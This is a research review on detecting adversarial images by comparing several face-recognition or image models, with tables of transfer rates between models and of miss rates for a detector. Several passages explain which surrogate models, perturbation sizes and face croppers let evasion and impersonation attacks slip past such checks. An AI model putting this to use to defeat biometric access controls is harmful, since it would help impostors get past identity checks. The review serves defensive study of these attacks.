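Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, come closest to simply checking one model's answer against another's. They trained two networks of different design on each dataset, such as a VGG16 and a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. They then fed both networks' probabilities for an image, 20 numbers in all, to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learned a curved boundary between clean and altered images. When the training and test attacks were the same, it classified 91% to 98% of images correctly.

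The method also did well on attacks it had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on one of four gradient-based attacks scored between 89% and 94% on the other attacks, which included noise and blur. Detectors trained on noise or blur were less reliable against the gradient-based attacks. A detector trained on blurred images scored 67% on CIFAR-10 against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a model's classification. On MNIST it scored 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

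Two choices in the experiment probably make the method look better than it is. First, Monteiro and colleagues increased each perturbation only until the attacked network made a mistake. An image that has only just fooled one network is less likely to fool another, so stopping there should make disagreement more common. They stopped there because smaller changes are harder to detect, but that reasoning applies to detectors that examine pixels. Second, they took the detector's images, including the clean ones, from the data used to train the two networks. Networks usually make fewer mistakes on images they were trained on, so the two would disagree more often on new clean images.

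Even so, false alarms were frequent. The accuracies and detection rates on CIFAR-10 together imply that the detector flagged roughly 7% to 11% of clean images in the tests with gradient-based attacks. The paper also does not compare the trained detector with simply checking whether the two networks named the same class, so it is unclear how much the detector improved on that check.

### Training the models to disagree

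Instead of hoping that separately trained networks will differ on adversarial images, a defender can train them to. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks together with the loss

J = Jₑ + λJₐ

Jₑ is the usual classification error on clean images, averaged over the networks. Jₐ is the average agreement between pairs of networks on the same images with random noise added, and λ is its weight. Agreement is the dot product of two networks' class probabilities, which is 1 if both are certain of the same class and 0 if they are certain of different ones. The loss penalises agreement on a noisy image even when both networks are right. Training needs no adversarial images, so the method does not depend on a particular attack.

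The detector uses a vote by rank. Each network gives 0 to its first choice of class, 1 to its second, and so on, and the detector adds up the ranks for each class. It flags the image if the lowest total is above a cut-off, which was 5 on CIFAR-10. For example, if three networks put "cat" first and two put it fourth, its total is 6, and the detector flags the image unless another class has a total of 5 or less.

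The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. In every row but the last, the attacker had full access to the five networks but tried only to make them misclassify images.

| Images | Classified correctly | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.6% | 4.6% |
| Random noise | 76.9% | 39.2% |
| FGSM | 10.8% | 99.8% |
| Basic iterative method (FGSM in small steps) | 8.0% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool | 37.5% | 42.6% |
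| Carlini-Wagner | 7.2% | 68.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, attacker unaware of the defence | 48.4% | 6.4% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change that makes a chosen wrong class outscore the others by a margin the attacker sets. The detector did worst when the attacker knew nothing about it. Almost half of those images caused no mistake, so the low detection rate is less serious than it looks. But a stronger version of the same attack left only 9.6% of images correctly classified while the detector flagged 7.0%, so at least 83% were both misclassified and unflagged. Bagnall and colleagues consider the changes in that version very large and do not explain the result. An image altered heavily enough to fool an ordinary network may start to contain features of the wrong class that all five networks recognise.

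An attacker who knew about the detector could modify the basic iterative method to also push the networks toward agreement. This lowered the detection rate from 48.8% to as low as 7.9%, but the modified attack fooled the networks less often.

The detector flagged 39.2% of the noisy images, even though the noise was faint enough to lower accuracy by less than five percentage points. A detector built from face models trained this way might therefore raise false alarms in poor light, which makes camera images noisier.

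### Detection as the number of networks grows

Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, asked how much each extra model contributes to detection. They trained 1,025 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same 18-layer architecture, varying only the random seed. They attacked one network and built the detectors using only the other 1,024.

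Each of those networks turns an image into 512 numbers just before its final layer, much as a face model computes an embedding. In the main design, a small detector takes one network's 512 numbers and estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. The system averages these estimates across up to ten networks, each with its own detector. Averaging several detectors can help even if they all use the same network, so the control uses ten detectors with different random starting weights on a single network.

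The table gives average accuracies over 100 trials, with equal numbers of clean and altered images.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | One network, one detector | One network, ten detectors | Ten networks, ten detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 81.9% | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| Basic iterative | Basic iterative | 78.8% | 80.5% | 86.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | 87.0% | 88.3% | 93.7% |
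| Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner | 76.7% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | 63.8% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | 59.7% | 60.2% | 60.1% |

When the detectors were trained and tested on the same attack, ten networks beat the control by 5 to 6 points. Extra detectors on one network added less than 2 points, so most of the gain came from having more networks. When the detectors were trained on a different attack from the one tested, adding networks could fail to help at all (last row).

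In a second design, one detector received a single number from each network. With eight numbers, it made no difference whether they came from eight networks or one. With 512 numbers, accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images was 92.2% when they came from 512 networks and 87.0% when they came from one. Using 1,024 networks raised accuracy to 94.1%, slightly higher than the first design's accuracy with ten.

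*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses only one network, a ResNet-18, on the same pictures and reports an AUC of 0.98 against PGD and 0.88 against FGSM. An AUC is not comparable with an accuracy, but a defender would want to know whether nine more networks improve on a detector like this before using them. *Learning to Verify* (2026) cites AlignFix, a 2025 defence that still uses agreement checking to fix perturbations in black-box attacks.

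### What a 94% transfer rate does to voting

Many of the altered images also fooled the networks that Steinberg and Munro had not attacked. These networks misclassified an average of 38% of the FGSM images, 59% of the basic iterative images and 94% of the Carlini-Wagner images. The researchers had made the Carlini-Wagner images with a high confidence setting so that they would also fool other networks. The FGSM figure includes the 21% of images that did not fool the target network. Among those that did, the average must be between 22% and 49%.

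A detector could combine the attacked network with two others and raise an alarm if any of them gives the right answer. By the miss-rate bounds for three models, it would miss between 88% and 94% of the Carlini-Wagner images. Ten other networks could in principle cut the miss rate to 41%, if each caught different images. But each network also misclassifies about 8% of clean test images, so every added network brings more false alarms.

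A real vote compares the classes that the networks predict, without knowing the right answer. Networks that are all wrong can still disagree, for example if one predicts a dog and another a frog. Steinberg and Munro do not report how often the wrong answers matched, so an actual vote could do better than these bounds. In face verification, a model can only accept or reject, so two models fooled by an evasion attack both reject and therefore agree. Face identification is closer to the classification case, since two fooled models may return different people from the gallery.

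The trained detectors did best on the Carlini-Wagner images, which transferred most. Those images should have been the hardest to catch if the detectors had depended on disagreement. Each detector instead looks for unusual patterns in one network's 512 numbers. An image can produce such a pattern even when all the networks misclassify it, and the labels don't preserve that information. Steinberg and Munro's results are therefore good evidence that several models can help to detect attacks, but weak evidence that disagreement among them does.

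### From ten classes to faces

It is doubtful whether face embeddings carry the same signal. In the FaceGuard experiments, Deb and colleagues found that features inside face-recognition models mainly represent identity and appear to hold little information that separates adversarial faces from real ones. MEAAD's results are more encouraging for embedding models, but those results rely on a ranked list of gallery images.

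Monteiro and colleagues' method would also have fewer inputs in face verification, where two models supply two similarity scores instead of 20 probabilities. A detector could still learn a boundary between clean and adversarial pairs of scores. It might improve on a fixed cut-off for the difference between the two scores by allowing for how the models usually differ. It would need adversarial faces to train on, and the cross-attack results above suggest that its accuracy would depend heavily on which attack produced them.

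False alarms are a bigger obstacle, and accuracy on a balanced test set understates the problem. An accuracy of 93.7% means that the detector flags 6.3% of clean images, if its errors fall evenly on clean and altered ones. Bagnall and colleagues' detector flagged 4.6% of clean images. Both rates are several times the 1% at which false alarms already far outnumbered real ones in the example of a million comparisons.

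Most of these tests also did not include attacks designed to evade the detector. Monteiro and colleagues, like Steinberg and Munro, attacked one network at a time and did not target the detection step, so their figures apply to an attacker who does not know that other models will check the image.

The missing experiment could use existing face models, since *RobFR* alone covers 15 openly described ones. Each model would score the same clean and adversarial pairs. The experiment would then measure the detection rate at a fixed, very low rate of disagreement on clean pairs, and compare it with the detection rate of one good model at a stricter threshold.

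## How often a perturbation made for one face model fools another

A disagreement detector catches an attack only if the attack fails on at least one of its models, so its value depends on how often attacks transfer between models. Published transfer rates between face models range from 1% to almost 100%. They vary with the two models, the size of the perturbation, the software that crops the face, and the people in the photographs.

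### An early comparison of fifteen models

In 2020, Yang and colleagues used each of their 15 models in turn as the surrogate and tested the altered images on the other 14. They attempted evasion on the 3,000 same-person pairs in LFW's standard set and impersonation on the 3,000 different-person pairs. No pixel value could change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Each model used the threshold that gave it the highest accuracy on LFW.

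The researchers published the rates as colour-coded grids, so the general patterns are clearer than the individual figures. Adversarial images transferred well between models from the same architecture family. Lightweight networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy to fool with images built on other models. Models trained with ArcFace, CosFace or AM-Softmax (a loss with the same formula as CosFace) tended to make the same mistakes. Images built on FaceNet, the only model in the set with a triplet loss, transferred worst. The researchers suggested that a mix of backbones and losses would limit transfer.

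One explanation for poor transfer is that face models rely on different parts of the face. Maps of the most influential regions differed between face models, whereas ordinary image classifiers tend to share such regions. A perturbation fitted closely to one face model may therefore concentrate on regions that another hardly uses.

Keeping a model secret gave limited protection. Yang and colleagues knew nothing about the design or training data of Microsoft's face-comparison service, but images they built on public models evaded it in 76.7% of attempts and achieved impersonation in 65.0%. The attacks succeeded less often against Tencent's service.

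### Same backbone or same loss

*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (Li and Shao, 2025) gives the individual rates from tests of 12 models on 3,000 LFW pairs, again with a limit of 8 brightness steps. All 12 model names appear in the 2020 list. The models fall into three groups of four. One group shares the IResNet50 backbone but differs in training loss, another shares the CosFace loss but differs in backbone, and the third is meant to share neither.

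That description of the last group is not quite right, because Yang and colleagues list its SphereFace and CosFace models with the same backbone, Sphere20. The table averages the rates over all combinations of surrogate and second model within a group, except that the third row leaves out this pair. It does so for the momentum attack and for the version of Li and Shao's attack that was strongest in these tests. Li and Shao's attack spreads the perturbation over features of the face that other models might use.

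| Group | Evasion, momentum attack | Impersonation, momentum attack | Evasion, Li and Shao's attack | Impersonation, Li and Shao's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same backbone, different losses | 96% (90–100%) | 81% (57–100%) | 99% | 87% |
| Same loss, different backbones | 83% (64–94%) | 77% (48–96%) | 93% | 84% |
| Different backbones and losses | 65% (45–82%) | 42% (24–67%) | 78% | 52% |

The ranges in brackets cover the individual pairs of models. The attacks fooled their surrogates at least 99% of the time, so the success rate on a second model is nearly the same as the transfer rate. Ordinary mistakes explain little of it, because even the least accurate of these models, at 98.2% on LFW, could misjudge at most 3.6% of either the matching or the non-matching unaltered image pairs.

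For evasion, changing the backbone lowered transfer much more than changing the loss did. In a detector made of three IResNet50 models with different losses, the models would almost never disagree about an evasion image. For impersonation, the two changes had similar effects on average, but the effect of changing the loss varied widely from one loss to another.

The next table shows some of the pairs, all with the momentum attack. Models whose names end in "IR" use IResNet50. SphereFace is an earlier loss that multiplies the angle between the embedding and the correct direction instead of adding to it, and Softmax is plain classification with no penalty. Li and Shao do not state their thresholds, so the table gives the thresholds Yang and colleagues published for models with the same names, converted to cosines.

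| Surrogate | Second model | What differs | Threshold of second model | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-IR | CosFace-IR | loss | 0.22 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Softmax-IR | ArcFace-IR | loss | 0.28 | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| CosFace-IR | SphereFace-IR | loss | 0.36 | 94.4% | 56.5% |
| SphereFace | CosFace | loss | 0.25 | 95.6% | 81.0% |
| MobileFace | ShuffleNetV1 | backbone | 0.19 | 93.4% | 96.3% |
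| ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | backbone | 0.23 | 83.3% | 60.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 | backbone | 0.19 | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| ArcFace | FaceNet | backbone and loss | 0.42 | 61.6% | 29.9% |
| FaceNet | ArcFace | backbone and loss | 0.28 | 45.4% | 23.9% |

The ArcFace-IR and CosFace-IR losses are two settings of the same formula, and images built on either model fooled the other more than 99% of the time for both aims. Images built on CosFace-IR achieved impersonation on SphereFace-IR only 56.5% of the time, even though the backbone was the same. A defender limited to one backbone can therefore gain some protection against impersonation by choosing the losses carefully.

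Transfer also depends on direction. Images built on ResNet50 evaded MobileNetV2 in 83.3% of cases, compared with 64.0% in the reverse direction. Since the attacker chooses the surrogate model, a defender should plan for the higher rate.

Differences in backbone and loss may not fully explain the low rates in the third group. Its four models are public downloads from different teams, while Yang and colleagues trained the other eight themselves, so the downloaded models probably also differ in training photographs and image preparation. Neither study includes two models with the same backbone and loss but different training photographs, which would be needed to isolate the effect of training data.

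### How hard the second model is to fool directly

A second model might resist transferred images because it differs from the model they were made on, or because it is generally hard to fool. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, offer some evidence for the second explanation. They built ROBFACE, a fixed set of altered faces, using an iResNet trained with the ArcFace loss, then tested nine systems on it, each with a different backbone. The share of images each system withstood correlated strongly with its resistance to a direct white-box attack. The correlation was 0.92 when the limit on changes applied to each pixel and 0.97 when it applied to their combined size.

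However, Zhang and Sun chose the images to produce a high correlation, using five of the systems to select about 1.6% of a much larger collection. The correlation was also high on the systems not used in the selection, but there were too few of them to be conclusive.

The older measurements only partly support the idea that a model that is harder to attack directly is also harder to fool with images made for other models. Yang and colleagues measured how much each model's input has to change before a direct attack succeeds. Among the four models trained with the CosFace loss, ResNet50 needed the largest change for evasion and was also the hardest to fool with images made for the other three. But MobileFace needed the second-largest change and was the easiest to fool that way, with an average evasion rate of 89%, so a defender can't choose a second model by its direct robustness alone.

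### Why impersonation usually transfers less

Impersonation transferred less than evasion in all three groups, although it was usually easier on the surrogate itself. When Yang and colleagues attacked each model directly with the momentum method, impersonation took a smaller change than evasion on all of the 15 except FaceNet. On ResNet50, half of the impersonation attempts succeeded with a change of 1.11 brightness steps or less, compared with 1.75 for evasion.

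A likelier reason is that impersonation has to move the embedding in a specific direction, whereas evasion does not. In a space of 512 dimensions, almost every direction leads away from a given point, so an evasion image works on a second model if it moves that model's embedding far enough in almost any direction. An impersonation image works only if it moves the embedding towards that of one particular person, and the second model may recognise that person by features the perturbation didn't change.

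The distance to the threshold also affects how often a perturbation fools another model, especially when the perturbation is small. Li and Shao repeated part of their test with a limit of 4 brightness steps, using MobileFace as the surrogate. The table compares the two limits for the momentum attack.

| Second model | Evasion, limit 4 | Impersonation, limit 4 | Evasion, limit 8 | Impersonation, limit 8 |
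|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 40.4% | 38.0% | 89.5% | 78.5% |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 44.2% | 70.5% | 93.4% | 96.3% |
| ResNet50 | 31.3% | 42.6% | 89.4% | 82.3% |

At the smaller limit, impersonation transferred better than evasion to two of the three models, the same two on which it had the greater advantage in direct attacks. On ShuffleNetV1, for example, the median change in direct attacks was 0.80 steps for impersonation and 1.39 for evasion. When the perturbation is small, the attack that needs less change seems to transfer better. When the limit is larger, evasion usually transfers better because it has many directions open to it.

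The thresholds in these tests suit benchmarking better than access control. FaceNet's threshold of 0.42, for example, is below the most lenient HYDRO threshold for another copy of the model. As with Mahmoudifar's system, stricter thresholds would favour evasion, so the gap between evasion and impersonation would probably be wider at an entrance or a bank than in the tables.

### Larger perturbations transfer better

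In the same comparison, larger perturbations fooled the other models much more often. At a limit of 4 steps, the momentum attack evaded MobileFace itself in 99.2% of cases, but the other three models in only 39% on average. Doubling the limit raised that average to 91%.

Fooling a model directly takes a much smaller change to the image than either limit allows. Across the 15 models in the 2020 study, the median change the momentum attack needed ranged from 0.8 to 1.9 brightness steps. Tests that stop as soon as the surrogate is fooled, as those of Monteiro and colleagues did, therefore make a disagreement detector look more effective than it is. An attacker who expects a second model has good reason to keep increasing the change up to the limit that a human observer or an image-quality check will tolerate.

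Face-swapping software shows a similar effect. An altered photograph can mislead the component that extracts a person's identity. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that an existing attack called TAIG succeeded 12% of the time with a perturbation limit of 0.02 and 49% with a limit of 0.05. An attack succeeded if searching a pool of 1,000 with the swapped picture no longer returned the right person first. Without any attack, this happened in 1.6% of cases.

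Their own method uses face-recognition models as surrogates, on the grounds that these vary less than complete face-swapping programs. It generates each image using eight ArcFace models at once and measures success by the swapped picture, so it does not give a transfer rate between two particular face models.

### Cropping the face differently

Two systems with the same recognition model can give different results for an altered photograph because they crop it differently. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, isolated this effect by using one ArcFace model both to build and to judge the attacks, and varying only the face detector and the resizing method. They attacked 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 celebrities, with the aim of evasion.

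The LowKey attack, limited to 8 brightness steps, succeeded every time when it and the recognition system used the same face detector. Its success rate fell to 22% when the attack used crops from the MediaPipe detector and the recognition system used OpenCV. That drop of 78 percentage points is as large as the difference between many pairs of separate models. The resizing method had little effect.

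This suggests a low-compute way to detect attacks by running one recognition model on two different crops of each photograph. For the MediaPipe images, a second crop from OpenCV would expose 78% of the attacks. But the protection depends on the attacker making a poor choice of face detector. The table gives LowKey's success rates for four of the face detectors an attacker might use.

| Detector used to build the attack | Lowest success with another detector | Highest success with another detector |
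|---|---|---|
| MediaPipe | 22% | 99% |
| Dlib | 23% | 96% |
| MTCNN | 66% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 90% | 97% |

An attacker who builds the images on OpenCV crops succeeds at least 90% of the time, whichever of the other six detectors the system uses, so a second crop would expose at most 10% of the attacks. Croft and colleagues also found that building an image for several detectors and resizing methods at once improved transfer by up to 27%.

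Cropping also matters when interpreting the other studies. Yang and colleagues used one detector, MTCNN, to crop and align every photograph before altering it, so their models all received versions of the same crop. Real systems from different suppliers would crop the photograph separately, which should make transfer lower than in the benchmark, at least when the attacker has not prepared for it. The effect of the half-pixel shift that Parlayıcı and colleagues tested is consistent with this.

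Different crops also change the scores of unaltered photographs. Croft and colleagues studied attacks, so a defender can't learn from their results how many honest users a two-crop detector would flag.

### Whose faces are in the photographs

Nearly all the rates above come from LFW or celebrity portraits. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, found that transfer can almost disappear on other faces. They used photographs from LFW and FairFace, a collection designed to be demographically balanced. They built evasion images with PGD on one model, limiting the combined size of all the changes, and tested them on another.

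| Photographs | Limit | Fooled the surrogate | Fooled the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.25 | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| FairFace | 0.25 | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| LFW | 0.75 | 99.8% | 87.6% |
| FairFace | 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.3% |

Kim and colleagues do not name the two models in this test. The thresholds they list for their three open models on LFW lie between 0.22 and 0.24.

At the smaller limit, the surrogate failed more than three times as often on FairFace photographs as on LFW, yet almost none of those failures transferred. Kim and colleagues attribute this to training data. More than 75% of the faces in both LFW and MS1MV3, a widely used training set, are of white people, while more than 75% of those in FairFace are not. They argue that models trained on few faces from a group do not arrange those faces in similar ways, so a change that moves one model's embedding far enough to cause a failure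 may have little effect on another's.

If that is right, a disagreement detector would catch far more attacks on people underrepresented in the training data. It would probably also raise more false alarms about them, because the same differences between models should affect unaltered photographs. Kim and colleagues did not measure false alarms. An operator would need the detection and false-alarm rates for each group of users, since an average over LFW could hide a large difference between groups.

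### From a convolutional network to a vision transformer

All the models in Li and Shao's tables are convolutional networks, which process an image with small filters that slide across it. A vision transformer seems a promising second model because it works so differently, dividing the image into patches and relating them to one another. The closest available evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested faces from an image generator instead of perturbed photographs. Each face visibly differed from the person it imitated in a chosen attribute, such as sex or race, but its embedding on the surrogate was close to that person's.

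The surrogate was a ResNet-100 trained with the ArcFace loss. The table gives the average success rate over the five attributes tested, for one of the two generators and at each model's LFW threshold.

| Model judging the faces | Training loss | Threshold | LFW | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-100 (the surrogate) | ArcFace | 0.24 | 93% | 92% |
| Inception-ResNet-101 | ArcFace | 0.22 | 92% | 76% |
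| Vision transformer | AdaFace | 0.23 | 81% | 53% |

The vision transformer accepted most of the faces, but fewer than the other convolutional network did, for every attribute and on both sets of photographs. The architecture may not explain the whole difference, because the transformer also had a different loss and different training photographs. The result also can't replace a test with perturbations, which could well transfer less. A generated face can contain real facial features that any competent model would accept, whereas a perturbation may exploit quirks of its surrogate model.

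The success of impersonation can depend heavily on the threshold. Kim and colleagues submitted the same generated faces to Amazon's face-comparison service without using its answers to improve them. For LFW photographs of people imitated by a male face, 48.0% passed at the default confidence threshold of 0.8, but only 7.1% at 0.99, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement. For FairFace photographs, almost none passed at either threshold.

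### What a detector would miss

The table shows the miss-rate bounds for a three-model detector, calculated from Li and Shao's rates for the momentum attack on LFW. In each row, the attacker uses the first model as the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Other two models | Limit | Evasion missed | Impersonation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-IR | CosFace-IR, Softmax-IR | 8 | 96.2–96.5% | 81.4–81.5% |
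| MobileFace | ShuffleNetV1, ResNet50 | 8 | 82.8–89.4% | 78.7–82.3% |
| MobileFace | ShuffleNetV1, ResNet50 | 4 | 0–31.3% | 13.0–42.6% |
| ArcFace | CosFace, FaceNet | 8 | 40.3–61.6% | 0–29.9% |
| CosFace | ArcFace, FaceNet | 8 | 28.7–61.5% | 0–29.5% |
| FaceNet | ArcFace, CosFace | 8 | 7.6–45.4% | 0–23.9% |

Three models that share a backbone detect almost no evasion attacks and fewer than one in five impersonations. Three lightweight or standard networks trained with the same loss do little better, unless the attacker keeps the perturbation small. The MobileFace set misses at most 31.3% of evasion images when the perturbation limit is 4, but at least 82.8% when the limit is 8.

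A detector that uses ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet does much better, catching at least 70% of impersonations whichever of the three the attacker uses as the surrogate. Li and Shao's own method is a stronger attack and reduces that advantage. Against it, with ArcFace as the surrogate, the detector would miss 61.2% to 73.5% of evasion images and 8.3% to 37.4% of impersonations.

The attacker may not have any of the three models. Suppose the images are made on SphereFace and must fool ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet. At least 21.2% of the momentum attack's evasion images (the sum of the three transfer rates minus 200%) and at most 62.4% would then succeed unnoticed, as would at most 27.9% of its impersonation images. The lower bound for evasion is still substantial because SphereFace and CosFace share a backbone.

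False alarms offset part of the gain from diversity. On unaltered LFW pairs, ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet are 99.5%, 98.7% and 99.2% accurate, so they disagree on between 0.8% and 2.6% of the pairs. For the three IResNet50 models in the first row, the range is 0.1% to 1.0%. The mixed set could therefore produce several times as many false alarms. These are easy photographs at lax thresholds, and both ranges would change at a real system's settings.

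### Averages instead of outcomes for each image

The table of missed attacks gives wide ranges for the mixed set because the published rates are averages. Li and Shao report that impersonation images built on ArcFace fooled CosFace 63.4% of the time and FaceNet 29.9% of the time, but not how many images fooled both. If the two models failed independently, the detector would miss 19.0% of these images. If every image that fooled FaceNet also fooled CosFace, it would miss 29.9%. The actual rate may be closer to the second figure, since the models' errors probably overlap.

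Researchers could measure how often all the models fail together without inventing a new attack, just by saving each model's decision on each image and counting the combinations. Zhang and Sun already did part of this when they selected their test images using a record of which candidates fooled each of the five systems. They have published the images, code and raw results, so others could run any set of face models on the same images and make the same count.

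However, the count would not represent ordinary attacks, because Zhang and Sun favoured images that fool many systems, which would exaggerate joint failures, and images that separate strong systems from weak ones, which would understate them. The full set of candidates before selection would be a better sample.

Testing on the ROBFACE images could also show whether one choice of models works for several kinds of attack. The images include small pixel changes, added glasses, face masks, and altered lighting, age and pose. In Zhang and Sun's tests, a system built on an attention network was among the most robust to changes of pose and the least robust to glasses. A second model that helps detect one kind of alteration may therefore be the most easily fooled by another.

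## Ten face models with nearly interchangeable embeddings, and an attempt to make models differ

Attacks often transfer between face models that different teams trained on different photographs, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. One explanation, from *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), builds on an earlier idea from Ilyas and others that image networks learn two kinds of features. Robust features are ones that a person would also use and that faint noise hardly affects. Non-robust features are patterns that go with the right answer in the training data but mean nothing to a person, and a small change to the pixels can remove or imitate them. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that imitates one of these features can fool several networks.

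Another explanation is the task itself. If there is one good way to tell people apart, separately trained models may all end up close to it and make similar mistakes. The main evidence for this comes from attempts to convert one face model's embeddings into another's.

### Mapping one model's embeddings onto another's

McNeely-White and colleagues took ten public models that together covered five backbones, five training sets and four types of loss. For each pair of models, they fitted a matrix M that approximates the second model's embedding of an image from the first model's embedding of the same image. They used 11,856 images from IJB-C for fitting and another 457,519 for testing. They cropped the images for each model with that model's own software.

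Suppose that the columns of a matrix X are the first model's embeddings of the fitting photographs, and the columns of Y are the second model's. The best linear map makes the total squared distance between M·X and Y as small as possible. The least-squares solution is:

M = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹

The best rotation minimises the same distance, but M may only turn the space, without stretching or skewing it. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of Y Xᵀ:

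Y Xᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ, M = U D Vᵀ

U and V rotate the space, and Σ stretches it. Replacing Σ with D, a diagonal matrix of ones, removes the stretching. The last entry of D is changed to −1 if M would otherwise produce a mirror image.

A two-dimensional example shows why raw comparisons between models fail. Suppose that model A gives Ana the embedding (1, 0) and Ben (0, 1), while model B gives Ana (0, 1) and Ben (−1, 0). A's embedding of Ben and B's embedding of Ana have a similarity score of 1, so a raw comparison would wrongly match Ben with Ana. Yet both models place the two people at right angles, and a 90-degree rotation, given by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), converts A's embeddings exactly into B's.

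Suppose a third model, C, gives Ana (0, 1) and Ben (−0.87, 0.5), which are only 60 degrees apart. Rotations preserve angles, so no rotation of A's embeddings can match both people, and the best one leaves each embedding 15 degrees off. A general linear map can match both, using the matrix with rows (0, −0.87) and (1, 0.5).

### How closely the models matched

At a false accept rate of 0.01, the ten models had an average true accept rate of 0.96 when each used only its own embeddings. When McNeely-White and colleagues compared one model's mapped embeddings with another's, the average was 0.95 for linear maps and 0.91 for rotations. The models are therefore nearly equivalent under a linear map, which raises the share of genuine pairs that fail from about 4% to 5%, but less so under a rotation, which raises it to 9%. A false accept rate of one in 100 is very lenient, and at stricter settings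 the smaller networks were worse at reproducing the larger ones' embeddings.

Two networks with different embeddings can still show high accuracy after mapping. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, had already mapped between ten networks that sort photographs into the same 1,000 classes, with a median accuracy loss of 1.9%. Each network multiplies its embedding by a matrix of class weights to get a score for every class. If the embeddings are long enough, there is usually a mapping M for which the second network's class weights, multiplied by M, equal the first network's. The combined network then gives the same answers as the first, however different the embeddings are. The face experiment avoids this problem because it compares the embeddings directly, on photographs from outside the models' training sets.

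Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar match between newer models. They fitted each map on 70% of the people in a set and tested it on the other 30%. The table gives true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.01. KPRPE is a vision transformer, while ArcFace and AdaFace are convolutional networks. CFP is a set of celebrity photographs, and they used only the frontal ones.

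| Models compared | Photographs | No map | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to AdaFace | LFW | 0.8% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| ArcFace to AdaFace | CFP | 1.2% | 68.4% | 62.3% |
| AdaFace to KPRPE | LFW | 1.0% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| AdaFace to KPRPE | CFP | 1.2% | 69.3% | 73.8% |

Comparing embeddings from different models is no better than guessing unless one model's embeddings are first mapped to the other's. After mapping, a transformer's embeddings match a convolutional network's about as well as two convolutional networks' embeddings match each other. A defender who adds a transformer to the detector for an unrelated view of the face may therefore get less variety than expected.

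*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) also fits such maps, from face embeddings into the spaces of general-purpose image models, and each fit takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. A thief who has an embedding from one model may be able to convert it for use with another, so storing embeddings from three models does not give an operator three independent secrets.

### Why agreement on ordinary photographs is not enough

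The experiments show only that a rotation nearly converts A's embeddings into B's on ordinary photographs. This helps a defender, because the two models give honest users similar scores and the detector raises fewer false alarms. If the rotation worked exactly for every possible image, a detector made of A and B would be useless, because rotations leave cosines unchanged and the two models would give the same score to every image, altered or not.

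An attack depends on how quickly the embedding changes as the pixels change, and two functions can have almost equal values while changing at very different rates. For example, adding a ripple with amplitude and wavelength 0.01 to a curve moves it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 6.3. Two face models could likewise agree closely on photographs but have very different gradients.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, tested this with pairs of image classifiers that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. They adjusted random pixels until the first network represented the result almost exactly as it represented a real picture, then measured how similar the second network's representations of the two images were. In a harsher version,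 they searched for images that the first network represented alike and the second represented as differently as possible.

All scores in the table run from 0 to 1. When two figures are given, each treats a different network of the pair as the first. Adversarial training means training a network on altered images with the correct labels.

| Training | Similarity on ordinary pictures | Similarity on the constructed images | Worst case |
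|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |

The ordinary networks behaved almost identically on real pictures but were insensitive to quite different changes to them. A disagreement detector would catch the worst-case images most easily, and such images exist even for models this similar. An attacker, however, looks for changes that both models respond to in the same way. The constructed images were also not small perturbations of photographs, so these scores cannot be converted into transfer rates.

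A direct test on face models would fit M on ordinary photographs, build a perturbation on A, and apply M to A's embedding of the altered face. If the result were as close to B's embedding of the same altered face as it is for an ordinary photograph, the models would be responding alike to the attack. This would also test the embedding-distance measure from the three-model example.

It would also be useful to know whether attacks transfer more often between models that map well onto each other. McNeely-White and colleagues' set includes two ResNet-100s that could help test this. They were trained on the same photographs and map well onto each other, but the one whose loss used only a tenth of the identities at a time maps poorly onto two Inception-ResNets and a MobileNet. If similar embeddings cause transfer, attacks built on that model should fool those three networks less often than attacks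 built on the other ResNet-100.

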